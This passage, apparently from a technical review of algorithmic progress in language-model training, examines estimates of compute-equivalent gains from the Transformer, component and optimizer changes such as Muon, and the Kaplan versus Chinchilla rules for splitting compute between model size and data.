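Other estimates of the gain at the training budgets of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, are lower than 77. Gundlach and colleagues cite a figure of 60 from Ho and colleagues. Sanderson and colleagues estimated 20 to 50 from the training compute reported in the paper that introduced the Transformer, which tested it on translation. In that paper, the smaller Transformer used $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs and did at least as well as a competing model that used $7.7 \times 10^{19}$, a ratio of 23. The larger Transformer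 used $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ and roughly matched a competing model that used $1.2 \times 10^{21}$, a ratio of 52.

These gains are all in the tens, which is close enough to be informative given that 77 is already an extrapolation. But the translation figures are lower than the fitted lines would suggest. For Transformers with the same two budgets, the fit for the older "Retro" design implies gains over an LSTM of about 90 and 175, between three and four times as large. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the translation comparisons use translation quality instead of loss, and the second compares the Transformer with an ensemble (several models working together) of convolutional networks rather than an LSTM. Training several models also raises the ensemble's compute, which should make the Transformer's gain look larger.

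None of this tests the figure for 2023, because a gain of several tens at $10^{18}$ or $10^{19}$ FLOPs could either keep growing with more compute or soon level off.

### Whether the design of a network changes its exponent

Before these experiments, many researchers thought that a better design lowers the scaling curve without making it steeper. The classic evidence is *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), which compared LSTMs with recurrent highway networks. The two update their memory quite differently, but both improved with more training data at the same exponent, 0.0656, to within 1 percent.

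That result has limited bearing on the Transformer, because both networks are recurrent, meaning they carry a memory from token to token. It also concerns the data exponent, and two networks can share a data exponent but have different compute exponents. If one has to grow faster to take advantage of additional text, it needs more operations for each further improvement. (The best model sizes for the two recurrent networks grew at about the same rate, so their compute exponents were probably similar too.) Gundlach and colleagues also mention a 2022 translation study by Bansal and colleagues, which did include mixtures of LSTM and Transformer components and found little difference between designs, but it too measured data exponents.

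Theoretical work often attributes the exponent to the training text. Barkeshli and colleagues trained Transformers on progressively simpler artificial text, down to text in which each token depends only on the one before it, and the exponents shifted steadily. This is good evidence that the data influence the exponent, but the study used only Transformers, so it does not show whether the network also does.

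The most direct support for a difference in exponents comes from speech. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) trained LSTMs and Transformers at Amazon on 23,000 hours of voice commands to predict the next fractions of a second of audio. The exponent relating loss to compute was 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the Transformer. The LSTM was better at small sizes, but the Transformer improved faster with compute and would eventually overtake it. Both networks had the same loss floor, which fits the assumption Gundlach and colleagues make for text.

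In speech, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM also grows with compute, but more slowly. The Transformer's exponent is 18 percent larger than the LSTM's, compared with 39 percent for text. With every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute, the gain grows by a factor of 1.4 instead of 1.9. Droppo and Elibol also gave their LSTM more help, adding layers as it grew and including two features that make deep networks easier to train: normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, and residual connections, which let information bypass a layer. This may be why the gap is smaller, but speech differs from text in too many ways to be sure.

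### Modern recurrent networks

If recurrence caused the flatter slope, modern recurrent networks should show it too. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) tested this at a far larger scale in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*. The xLSTM is a redesigned LSTM that can process the tokens of a training text in parallel. Like a Transformer, it alternates layers that combine information across tokens with layers that work on each token separately. Some of the researchers work at NXAI, the company that develops the xLSTM.

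Beck and colleagues trained 672 models with between 80 million and 7 billion parameters, mostly on sequences of 8,192 tokens. The runs used from $2.8 \times 10^{18}$ to $8.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, so the largest exceeded the 2023 level to which Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate. The xLSTM had a lower loss than the Transformer at every level of compute. With 22 training tokens per parameter, the exponent was 0.047 for the xLSTM and 0.050 for the Transformer, and the two were even closer with more tokens per parameter. Beck and colleagues subtracted no floor, so these exponents can be compared with each other but not with 0.067 and 0.093. The Transformer's exponent is about 6 percent larger. Taken literally, this means the xLSTM's advantage shrinks by about 14 percent with every tenfold increase in compute.

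The xLSTM probably leads because it needs less compute to process long texts. Its compute grows in proportion to the length of the text, while that of self-attention grows with the square of the length. A developer can therefore train a larger xLSTM with the same compute. Beck and colleagues found that the best xLSTMs and the best Transformers of the same size had about the same loss, and that the xLSTM's advantage increased with the length of the training sequences. They also cite Shen and colleagues (2024), who found that other designs whose compute grows in proportion to text length scaled about as well as Transformers.

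So a network can process text recurrently and still improve with compute almost as fast as a Transformer. The flat slope that Gundlach and colleagues found must come from something other than recurrence, either the older LSTM's design or the way they trained it. The older LSTM is still a reasonable reference for a history that begins in 2012, because the xLSTM didn't exist then. But the finding weakens the case that self-attention makes the gain grow with compute. The Transformer and the xLSTM share greater depth, separate layers for each token and better training methods, and any of these might be responsible.

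A few larger LSTM runs could settle much of the uncertainty. The fitted line predicts a loss of about 3.71 for an LSTM trained on the same text with $10^{20}$ FLOPs. If the gap between the exponents were a quarter smaller, the loss would be about 3.61, and if it were a quarter larger, about 3.83. These differences should be easy to measure, and each run would use about one three-thousandth of the compute that Beck and colleagues used for their study.

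## Component and optimizer changes within the Transformer

Since 2017, researchers have mostly kept the basic Transformer and changed its parts or how they train it. These changes are easier to study than the move from LSTMs to Transformers, because a researcher can undo one and leave the rest alone. Each saves far less compute than that move did. Most seem to save about the same factor at every scale tested so far, but researchers disagree about whether this holds for the newest optimizers, such as Muon.

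### What the components do

A Transformer's layers mostly multiply and add. An activation function is a simple nonlinear step between them. Without it, a stack of such layers could do no more than a single layer. The older GeLU function lets large positive numbers through and pushes negative ones towards zero. SwiGLU uses extra parameters to control how much of each number passes through.

Normalization keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range. LayerNorm subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, while RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by their root mean square. The original Transformer normalized after each attention step, and most newer ones normalize before it.

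Self-attention by itself ignores word order, so developers add a positional encoding. The original sinusoidal encoding adds fixed sine and cosine values, determined by the token's position, to each token's representation. Rotary encoding rotates the representations by an angle that depends on position, so comparisons between tokens also reflect how far apart they are.

An optimizer is the rule that computes each adjustment to a model's parameters during training. It starts from the gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. SGD moves every parameter in proportion to its gradient. AdamW also tracks how large each parameter's recent gradients have been and scales its steps accordingly. A learning-rate schedule changes the size of the steps during training, usually raising it briefly and then lowering it over a long period.

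### Undoing one change at a time

Gundlach and colleagues measured these changes on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter. They swapped one component at a time and tried at least three learning rates for each version. They compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that all versions reached.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
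|---|---|
| GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Sinusoidal to rotary encoding | 1.44 |
| Normalization after attention to normalization before it | 1.87 |
| LayerNorm to RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Best against worst learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |
| SGD to AdamW | 1.67 |

A full run of this size takes about $1.6 \times 10^{15}$ FLOPs, roughly an eight-millionth of the 2023 level used above.

The figure for rotary encoding probably depends on the training sequence length, which was only 128 tokens. Gundlach and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 10 to 30 percent. Sanderson and colleagues put the gain at a factor of 1.7, but they got this by comparing two published models, with 110 million and 65 million parameters, that trained for the same number of steps and performed about equally well.

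The gain from AdamW depends on how well SGD is tuned. The 1.67 figure comes from comparing AdamW with SGD at a batch size of 64 sequences, using the settings that nearly closed the gap in the 2025 study mentioned earlier. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to train larger Transformers with SGD at batch sizes above 128, so a less careful comparison would have credited AdamW with a much larger gain.

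### Whether these gains change with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the gains change with compute by comparing the scaling curves of their modern Transformer and the "Retro" version, which reverts the activation function, normalization, positional encoding and schedule together. The curves' exponents, 0.093 and 0.089, are so close that the researchers treat the gain from these four changes as scale-invariant.

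That reading is reasonable, but the exponents differ by 0.004. If the difference is real, the gain would grow by about 10 percent with every tenfold increase in compute and double between $10^{15}$ FLOPs and the 2023 level. Chen and colleagues reported a similar figure, 12 percent, for their network that becomes deeper during training, and they present it as a real change of exponent. The statistical error on each exponent is at most 0.001, but it reflects only how closely the points follow the line. Slightly better tuning of one design at the larger sizes could produce a gap this small.

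The comparison also tests the four changes only together. Gundlach and colleagues infer that none of them changes the exponent much by itself, but a gain that grows with scale could offset another that shrinks.

Both Transformers use AdamW, so this comparison does not measure the optimizer's effect. In a separate scaling study, Gundlach and colleagues found that the SGD and AdamW scaling curves had similar slopes, although the SGD runs were less stable and their curve bent slightly near the start.

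### Why the gains do not multiply

SwiGLU, rotary encoding and two normalization changes separate the Retro Transformer from the modern one. If their gains were independent, they would multiply to $1.17 \times 1.44 \times 1.87 \times 1.09 = 3.43$, and a few percent from the schedule would bring the predicted gain to 3.55. The measured gain is only 1.33. When Gundlach and colleagues include the move from LSTMs, the predicted gain is 21.7 and the measured gain is 7.9.

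The larger pair of numbers adds little evidence, since the prediction is about 2.7 times too high in both cases. The prediction includes the step from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer as a single gain of about 6, and dividing 7.9 by 1.33 also gives about 6. The whole discrepancy therefore comes from the four later changes.

Removing one component from a modern Transformer may hurt performance by more than that component contributed to progress since 2017. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably perform worse there than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it, so testing each old part this way would overestimate how much each new part had contributed.

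If two components did the same job, so that either could stabilize training alone, removing one would do little harm because the other would still be there. The product of their separate gains would then be lower than their combined gain. A product higher than the combined gain suggests that the components depend on each other.

The size of the effect is uncertain, however. The 1.33 comes from fitted scaling curves, but Gundlach and colleagues report in a footnote that the individual training curves give 2.7, only about a quarter below the predicted 3.55. The training curves seem the better basis because the single-component gains also come from training curves. The 1.33 also requires extrapolating both fitted lines below $10^{16}$ FLOPs, where their data begin.

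Sanderson and colleagues ran the reverse experiment, adding components to a plain model. In their smaller model, the separate gains from three additions multiply to 3.65, and the measured gain from all three together was 3.48. In the larger model, the figures were 1.92 and 1.80. Although the components and set-up were different, these results also suggest that multiplying separate gains may be only slightly wrong.

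### The experiments of Sanderson and colleagues

Sanderson and colleagues tested their distinction between compute-independent methods, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent methods, which help mainly in large runs. They used nanoGPT, a small public program for training models like GPT-2, to train a compact model of about 50 million parameters and a full-size model of about 110 million. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, while the full-size model needs roughly 600,000 to converge.

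The target was the baseline's loss at the last step. A method that reached it after 25,000 steps had a gain of 2. If a method never reached the target, the comparison was reversed, using the number of steps the baseline had needed to match that method's best loss.

| Method | Lowest loss, compact | Gain, compact | Lowest loss, full | Gain, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.799 | 1.00 | 3.542 | 1.00 |
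| LayerNorm | 3.725 | 1.84 | 3.498 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 3.725 | 1.87 | 3.398 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 3.794 | 1.06 | 3.532 | 1.00 |
| These three together | 3.656 | 3.48 | 3.287 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 3.846 | 0.67 | 3.535 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 3.886 | 0.52 | 3.418 | 0.96 |

(FlashAttention performs the same attention calculation faster, so it should leave the loss nearly unchanged.)

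Sanderson and colleagues classify the first three methods as compute-independent, but the methods' combined gain fell from 3.48 to 1.80 when the model roughly doubled in size. That makes the gain scale-dependent by the definition used here, and another fall of the same proportion would eliminate it. Sanderson and colleagues mention only that the benefits were slightly smaller in the full model.

But the losses in the same table show a larger gain for the full model. The three methods together lowered its loss by 0.26, compared with 0.14 for the compact model. For both columns to be right, the compact model would have to improve by 0.14 over its last 36,000 steps and the full model by 0.26 over its last 22,000. Differently shaped training curves might explain some of this, but the difference in shape would have to be large.

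Two other entries for the full model are inconsistent with how the gains are calculated. Multi-query attention and sparse attention both ended with a lower loss than the baseline, so their gains should be at least 1, but the table gives 0.93 and 0.96. The difference in loss is small enough to be noise for multi-query attention, but for sparse attention it is 0.12, which is larger than the difference for LayerNorm, whose supposed gain is 1.42. The full-model gains are therefore too unreliable to show either that the first group's gains shrink with scale or that the second group's merely catch up.

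Testing multi-query attention on training loss is also a problem, because the test can detect only the method's drawback. A Transformer runs several attention calculations in parallel, and when it generates text it stores information about earlier tokens for each of them. Multi-query attention makes these calculations share one store, which saves memory. In the original 2019 experiments, which Sanderson and colleagues describe, multi-query attention cut the time to generate a token from 46 microseconds to 3.8, left training time almost unchanged and made predictions slightly worse. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge the benefit when the model is in use, but they still count the rise from 0.67 to 0.93 as support for their classification. At most, the rise suggests that the drawback becomes smaller in larger models.

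Sparse attention has a similar problem. It compares each token with only some of the earlier ones to reduce the arithmetic in each step when texts are long. The experiment counts steps as if each required the same amount of arithmetic, so it leaves out this saving.

### Newer optimizers and model size

AdamW adjusts the step for each parameter separately. Muon instead treats a layer's parameters as a matrix and changes the whole update so that it is about equally strong in every direction, which makes weak patterns in the gradient affect the update about as much as strong ones. The related optimizers Shampoo and SOAP also multiply gradients by matrices.

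Inventors of new optimizers have often claimed that their methods train models twice as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) attributes many of these claims to poorly tuned baselines. In one widely copied recipe for a 100-million-parameter model, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast.

Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten alternatives on models with 130 million to 520 million parameters, using one to eight times the usual recommended amount of text, and tested a few of them on models with up to 1.2 billion parameters. No alternative had a gain over AdamW above 1.4. The best were all matrix-based, and their gains fell to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. For a given model size, the gain grew with the amount of text. Wen and colleagues predicted from a fit to 16 runs that Muon would do slightly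 worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, suspect that the decline comes from the settings. They trained models of four sizes, from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with shapes from the earlier study. They tuned each optimizer on the smallest model. For the larger models, they adjusted the learning rate by a rule derived for that optimizer and reduced weight decay (a steady shrinking of the parameters) as width increased. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo all kept a gain of about 1.4. The gains quickly disappeared when the settings stayed the same at every size. When Muon followed a scaling rule that works well for AdamW, its gain at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1, about what Wen and colleagues had found.

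Small tuning errors matter because a 2 percent difference in loss can correspond to a 40 percent difference in compute, which is as large as Muon's entire advantage.

Wen and colleagues chose the settings for their largest models, at 1.2 billion parameters, using a formula fitted to the best settings for smaller models. A full search at that size improved the loss by no more than 0.003, but they ran this check only for AdamW, so Muon could still have been badly tuned. Qiu and colleagues have stronger evidence of good tuning, because they tried doubling and halving the learning rate and weight decay of all four optimizers on their larger models and found no improvement.

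Batch size doesn't explain the disagreement. Matrix-based optimizers such as Muon benefit from large batches, and Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000 tokens, compared with about 120,000 for Qiu and colleagues. Wen and colleagues' results should therefore have been more favourable to Muon.

Other results mostly support a steady gain. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon became less effective as models grew, while the variant D-Muon did well in every setting tested. This difference suggests that the underlying method still works in larger models. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) compares AdamW, Muon and a new variant, MuonMD, and finds nearly identical exponents of about 0.05. At a loss of 2.635, Muon needed 1.55 times less compute than AdamW, and MuonMD needed 2.01 times less.

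*Muon* (2025) reports that the Muon optimizer needed 48 to 52 percent of AdamW's compute, and that the saving increased slightly with model size. But the experiments matched the size of Muon's updates to AdamW's so that both could use the same settings, which may not be the best for either.

### What a fitted curve can show about an optimizer

The prediction that Muon will fall behind at 7 billion parameters faces another objection. In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) did more than 250 training runs with five optimizers, on models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They first fitted a separate curve for each optimizer, with one term for model size, one for the amount of training text, and a constant floor. For AdamW, the exponents were 0.49 for model size and 0.38 for text. For Muon, they were 0.40 and 0.27.

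These numbers are weak evidence that AdamW improves faster with scale. The same fits give AdamW a floor of 2.11 and Muon one of 1.90, although the floor should depend on the text and not on the optimizer. Over such a short range, a higher floor with steeper exponents fits the data almost as well as a lower floor with flatter ones, but the two curves can diverge outside that range. Volkova and colleagues found that leaving out a single run could change the fitted parameters substantially while hardly affecting the curve within the data.

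They therefore propose fitting the exponents once, for AdamW, and giving every other optimizer just two factors:

$$L = \frac{A}{(\rho_N N)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(\rho_D D)^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $\rho_N$ and $\rho_D$ are the factors by which the new optimizer multiplies the effective model size and the effective amount of training text. If training takes $6ND$ operations and the developer splits the compute budget optimally between model size and data for each optimizer, the new optimizer with compute $C$ matches AdamW with compute $\rho_N\rho_D C$, a gain of $\rho_N\rho_D$ at every scale. The formula gives steadier estimates, but it assumes that the gain is scale-invariant, so a good fit over this range can't prove that the gain would stay constant far beyond it.

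Qiu and colleagues found that the best ratio of text to parameters was 9.6 tokens per parameter for Adam and 7.4 for Muon, which allows a rough check on what kind of gain Muon provides. If the two exponents were equal and Muon only made better use of text, the best ratio should fall by a factor equal to Muon's gain. It fell by a factor of 1.3, close to the measured gain of 1.4.

In theory, the choice of optimizer could change the scaling exponent. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, studied a simplified model in which only the final layer learns. When data has a few strong patterns and many weak ones, ordinary gradient descent learns the strong patterns first and leaves many weak ones unlearned. An optimizer that treats directions more equally can use additional parameters to learn the weak patterns. For data roughly like natural language, the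 exponent relating loss to model size was 0.16 with a stand-in for AdamW and 0.31 with a stand-in for Muon.

If this held in real language models, Muon's advantage, measured in parameters, would grow about sixfold between 190 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues found no such growth. Ramani and Jain leave open whether the effect exists in large models. Their simplified model has no attention and doesn't learn its own internal representations, so the language-model experiments are better evidence.

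Those experiments cover a narrow range of compute, though. At 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with 1.4 billion parameters takes about $2.4 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs, only about 54 times as much as training one with 190 million. A gain that grew or shrank by a few percent with every tenfold increase in compute would look constant.

### Fewer operations or less time

An optimizer can save arithmetic and still take longer. Training time depends on several things at once:

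$$\text{time} = \frac{\text{FLOPs}}{\text{number of chips} \times \text{peak speed per chip} \times \text{utilization}}$$

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. A better algorithm reduces the FLOPs needed to reach a given loss, while better systems engineering raises utilization or makes faster arithmetic possible.

*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares Muon and AdamW on two language models and two image models, starting each pair from the same initial parameters. With equal amounts of data, Muon outperformed AdamW in every main comparison. By measured training time, Muon still did better on images, but AdamW did better on language. The standard Muon code spent more than half of the training time computing updates, so Muon loses its advantage unless it also halves the number of steps.

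The overhead depends partly on engineering. Wen and colleagues cite work that reduces the extra computation per step to under 10 percent. Muon does its extra computation once per step, regardless of how many tokens the step covers, so the relative overhead is smaller with large batches. The gains of 1.4 that Qiu and colleagues report exclude the optimizer's own computation.

The same distinction applies to nanoGPT speedruns, in which volunteers compete to train a small GPT-2-like model to a target loss as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Fixing the hardware removes the benefit of newer chips, but a new record can still come from a better training method or faster code. Separating the two would require counting the FLOPs used in each record run, including the optimizer's.

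The 700-fold fall in the time needed to match GPT-2 must also be separated into hardware and algorithmic gains. If faster chips and better use of them accounted for a factor of 20, for example, the algorithmic gain would be a factor of 35. These figures would apply only to models as good as GPT-2. Speedrun participants choose every setting for one small model, so their records can't show whether the same methods would save as much in a larger run.

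## Splitting compute between model size and data

With a fixed compute budget, increasing a model's size means training it on less text. A model that is too small can't learn everything useful in its training text, while one that is too large has too little text to make good use of its parameters. The gain from a better split varies with scale, even though the architecture, optimizer and source of the text stay the same.

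### Two rules for the same budget

Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, published the first influential rule for this split in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that the best number of parameters grows with compute $C$ as $C^{0.73}$, and the amount of text as only $C^{0.27}$. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model about 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text.

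Two years later, DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* recommended increasing both about equally, so that ten times the compute means roughly 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the text. The DeepMind researchers trained over 400 models and estimated the exponent for model size in three ways:

- They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. This gave 0.50.
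- They fixed nine budgets between $6 \times 10^{18}$ and $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs and varied the model size within each. The loss formed a valley with the best size at the bottom, and the exponent was 0.49.
- They fitted a formula to all the final losses, which gave 0.46.

The usual shorthand for their result is 20 tokens per parameter.

DeepMind tested its rule with Chinchilla, which used the same compute as its earlier model Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and Gopher scored 60.0 percent. Chinchilla also had a newer optimizer and a slightly different tokenizer, so the split between model size and data may not explain the whole difference. But a smaller test at $10^{21}$ FLOPs, which compared the model sizes the two rules recommend, also clearly favoured DeepMind's rule.

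### Calculating the wasted compute

Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's rule if DeepMind's fitted formula were exactly true:

$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited text. For a given budget, the best split is the one at which moving a little compute from one to the other no longer helps. This happens when 0.34 times the size term equals 0.28 times the text term. The reducible loss is then a power law in compute, and solving it for compute gives the least that any split needs to reach a loss $L$:

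$$C_{\text{best}}(L) = \frac{5.4 \times 10^{19}}{(L-1.69)^{6.5}}$$

Kaplan's rule, converted to the same units, is

$$N = 3.6 \times 10^{-6}\,C^{0.73}, \qquad D = 4.6 \times 10^{4}\,C^{0.27}$$

Putting these values into the loss formula gives the loss of a model that follows the rule. The wasted compute, $M(C)$, is the budget $C$ divided by the compute the best split would need to reach the same loss.

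With $10^{24}$ FLOPs, for example, Kaplan's rule gives 1.2 trillion parameters and 140 billion tokens. The size term is 0.03 and the text term is 0.31, so the reducible loss is 0.34. The best split would reach that loss with $5.7 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, so $M$ is about 18.

| Budget in FLOPs | Kaplan's rule: parameters, tokens | Best split: parameters, tokens | $M(C)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{16}$ | 1.7 million, 960 million | 10 million, 170 million | 2.6 |
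| $10^{19}$ | 270 million, 6.2 billion | 230 million, 7.3 billion | 1.0 |
| $10^{20}$ | 1.4 billion, 12 billion | 640 million, 26 billion | 1.2 |
| $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ | 50 billion, 43 billion | 5.8 billion, 370 billion | 3.7 |
| $10^{24}$ | 1.2 trillion, 140 billion | 41 billion, 4 trillion | 18 |
| $10^{25}$ | 6.4 trillion, 260 billion | 120 billion, 14 trillion | 46 |

The waste first shrinks and then grows because the two rules give the same model size at about $6 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs. Kaplan's rule makes the model too small below that point and too large above it. Small departures from the best size waste little compute because the loss curve is nearly flat around its minimum. At $10^{20}$ FLOPs, Kaplan's model is more than twice the best size, but the waste is only about 20 percent.

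Further up, the shortage of text becomes serious. At $10^{24}$ FLOPs the text term is ten times the size term, yet the rule still puts most additional compute into size. The reducible loss eventually falls with an exponent of only 0.076, about half that of the best split, and the waste grows roughly as $C^{0.51}$, or threefold for every tenfold increase in compute. (Gundlach and colleagues suggest this power law as an approximation from about $10^{23}$ FLOPs, but at that budget it gives 3 and the full formula gives 7.3.)

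### How much the constants matter

Because the formula for $C_{\text{best}}$ raises the reducible loss to the power 6.5, small changes in the constants have a large effect on $M$. Gundlach and colleagues round the two exponents to 0.34 and 0.28. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give them as 0.3392 and 0.2849. They also give the constants from a second fit, by *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which partially reconstructed DeepMind's data and questioned the original fit. Repeating the calculation with each set gives:

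| Budget in FLOPs | Rounded exponents | Unrounded exponents | Second fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{16}$ | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| $10^{19}$ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| $10^{20}$ | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| $10^{24}$ | 18 | 13 | 7.8 |
| $10^{25}$ | 46 | 33 | 17 |

The second fit is probably more reliable. At $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, its best split is about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with DeepMind's first two methods and with Chinchilla. The rounded formula gives 64 tokens per parameter at that compute and about 120 at $10^{25}$ FLOPs. In all three versions, the waste grows with compute above $10^{19}$ FLOPs, but a factor of 2.4 is more plausible than 3.7 for the 2023 level.

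### Why Kaplan's rule went wrong

Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result and then removed its likely faults one at a time. For *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, they did more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text. The exponent for model size fell at each step:

| Set-up | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
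|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Counting the last layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Settings tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

(Kaplan and colleagues originally measured 0.88. They got 0.73 by estimating what would have happened with smaller batches.)

The last layer of a language model turns its internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of their counts of parameters and compute. It accounts for about 10 percent of the compute in the larger models but about 90 percent in the smallest, so leaving it out makes the best model size seem to grow faster as compute increases than it does.

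Kaplan's runs all used a warm-up (the initial rise in the learning rate) of about 1.57 billion tokens, which is more text than the smallest models should be trained on in total. These models had to train for longer just to finish the warm-up. As a result, the best amount of text seemed large for small compute budgets and seemed to grow very slowly with compute.

The fixed batch size of about 524,000 tokens caused a similar problem. With so much text in each step, a small model trained for only a few hundred steps. When Porian and colleagues chose the batch size, the learning rate and one AdamW setting separately for each model size, they found an exponent close to 0.5.

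DeepMind had instead blamed how Kaplan's runs lowered the learning rate over time. Correcting this changed the exponent by only 0.03, and the final experiments reached DeepMind's value with a constant learning rate.

Pearce and Song attribute more of the disagreement to how parameters were counted. They used DeepMind's formula to generate artificial training curves for models of the sizes Kaplan had studied, leaving the vocabulary parameters out of the count. A power law fitted to these curves had an exponent of 0.74 with DeepMind's constants and 0.78 with those from the second fit, close to Kaplan's 0.73. When they trained real models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, the exponent was 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the vocabulary. Porian and colleagues point out that this explains Kaplan's adjusted figure of 0.73, but not the 0.88 that came directly from the runs. Either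 way, much of the disagreement came from how the two groups counted, not only from how their models learned.

How parameters are counted also affects the lower end of $M(C)$. The 1.7 million parameters that Kaplan's rule gives at $10^{16}$ FLOPs exclude the vocabulary. With Pearce and Song's conversion, the whole model would have about 7 million parameters, and training it would actually take about $4 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPs. The waste would then be about 1.3 instead of 2.6, so much of the apparent inefficiency at small budgets comes from how parameters are counted. At large budgets the correction hardly matters, because the vocabulary is a negligible share of the parameters.

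Kaplan's error shows that a rule can fit small runs closely and still be wrong for large ones. When Porian and colleagues reproduced the mistaken law, it fitted their data almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.998 or better (1 is a perfect fit). The faults were worst in the smallest models and would have mattered little in large ones. But they changed the slope of the fitted line, so extending it gave wrong predictions even at budgets where the faults had nearly disappeared. The losses were a better way to detect the problem than the fit for model size. A curve fitted to the losses of the fully tuned runs correctly predicted the loss of a larger run, while the curves from the other set-ups extrapolated poorly.

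Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their scaling laws conflict when extrapolated. At around $10^{24}$ FLOPs, their law for compute predicted a lower loss than their law for data allowed with so little text. They concluded that the laws must break down at or before that point, though their estimate of the point was uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction.

### Whether developers followed the rule

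$M(C)$ is the compute developers would have saved if they had been following Kaplan's rule exactly. Gundlach and colleagues say it is unclear how developers chose the sizes of many models. Porian and colleagues write that the rule influenced the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 and several later models, but that doesn't mean their developers followed it exactly.

We can check this using the sizes DeepMind lists for large models of the time. In the table below, the lower end of each range comes from the second fit and the upper end from the rounded formula.

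| Model | Actual parameters, tokens | Kaplan's rule: parameters, tokens | Waste as trained | Waste under Kaplan's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion, 300 billion | 510 billion, 100 billion | 1.6–3.0 | 5.5–11 |
| Gopher | 280 billion, 300 billion | 720 billion, 115 billion | 2.0–3.9 | 6.3–13 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion, 270 billion | 1.1 trillion, 130 billion | 2.9–6.3 | 7.4–17 |

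GPT-3 had about a third of the parameters that the rule recommends and was trained on three times as much text. All three models still wasted a lot of compute, but much less than they would have if their developers had followed the rule. The developers kept the text at around 300 billion tokens while making the models larger, so the waste grew from one model to the next. Kaplan and colleagues had noted that hardware constraints usually lead researchers to train smaller models for longer than the rule advises.

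The rule also dates from January 2020, so it can't describe how developers chose model sizes before then. The factor of 3.7 that Gundlach and colleagues include in their total for 2012 to 2023 is therefore a potential gain over a published rule. Nobody has measured how much developers as a whole gained.

This gain also differs in kind from those of the Transformer or a better optimizer, because it came from DeepMind correcting a mistaken extrapolation. A developer who had ignored the published advice and compared a few model sizes at a suitable budget would have gained little from the correction. A developer can benefit from it only once. $M(C)$ keeps rising as budgets grow, but a developer who already splits compute well gains nothing from the increase.

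### Training on more text than the rule advises

Twenty tokens per parameter is the best ratio only if the aim is the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. When a model is in use, it performs about two operations per parameter for every token it processes, so a smaller model needs less compute per token. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that developers now train many models on far more than twenty tokens per parameter for this reason.

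Matching a larger model's loss by training a smaller one on more data can take fairly little extra compute. According to the second fit, a model with 35 billion parameters, half as many as Chinchilla, would match Chinchilla's loss if it trained on about 3.6 trillion tokens, or 104 per parameter. Training it would take 30 percent more compute than training Chinchilla, but running it would take half as much per token. Its total compute for training and use would be lower than Chinchilla's once it had processed about 2.5 trillion tokens in use.

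A compute-equivalent gain based only on training compute would show this choice as a 1.3-fold loss of efficiency. Historical comparisons that ignore the compute used to run models can therefore understate progress when developers switch to training smaller models for longer.

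## Mixture-of-experts models and the dispute over their gain

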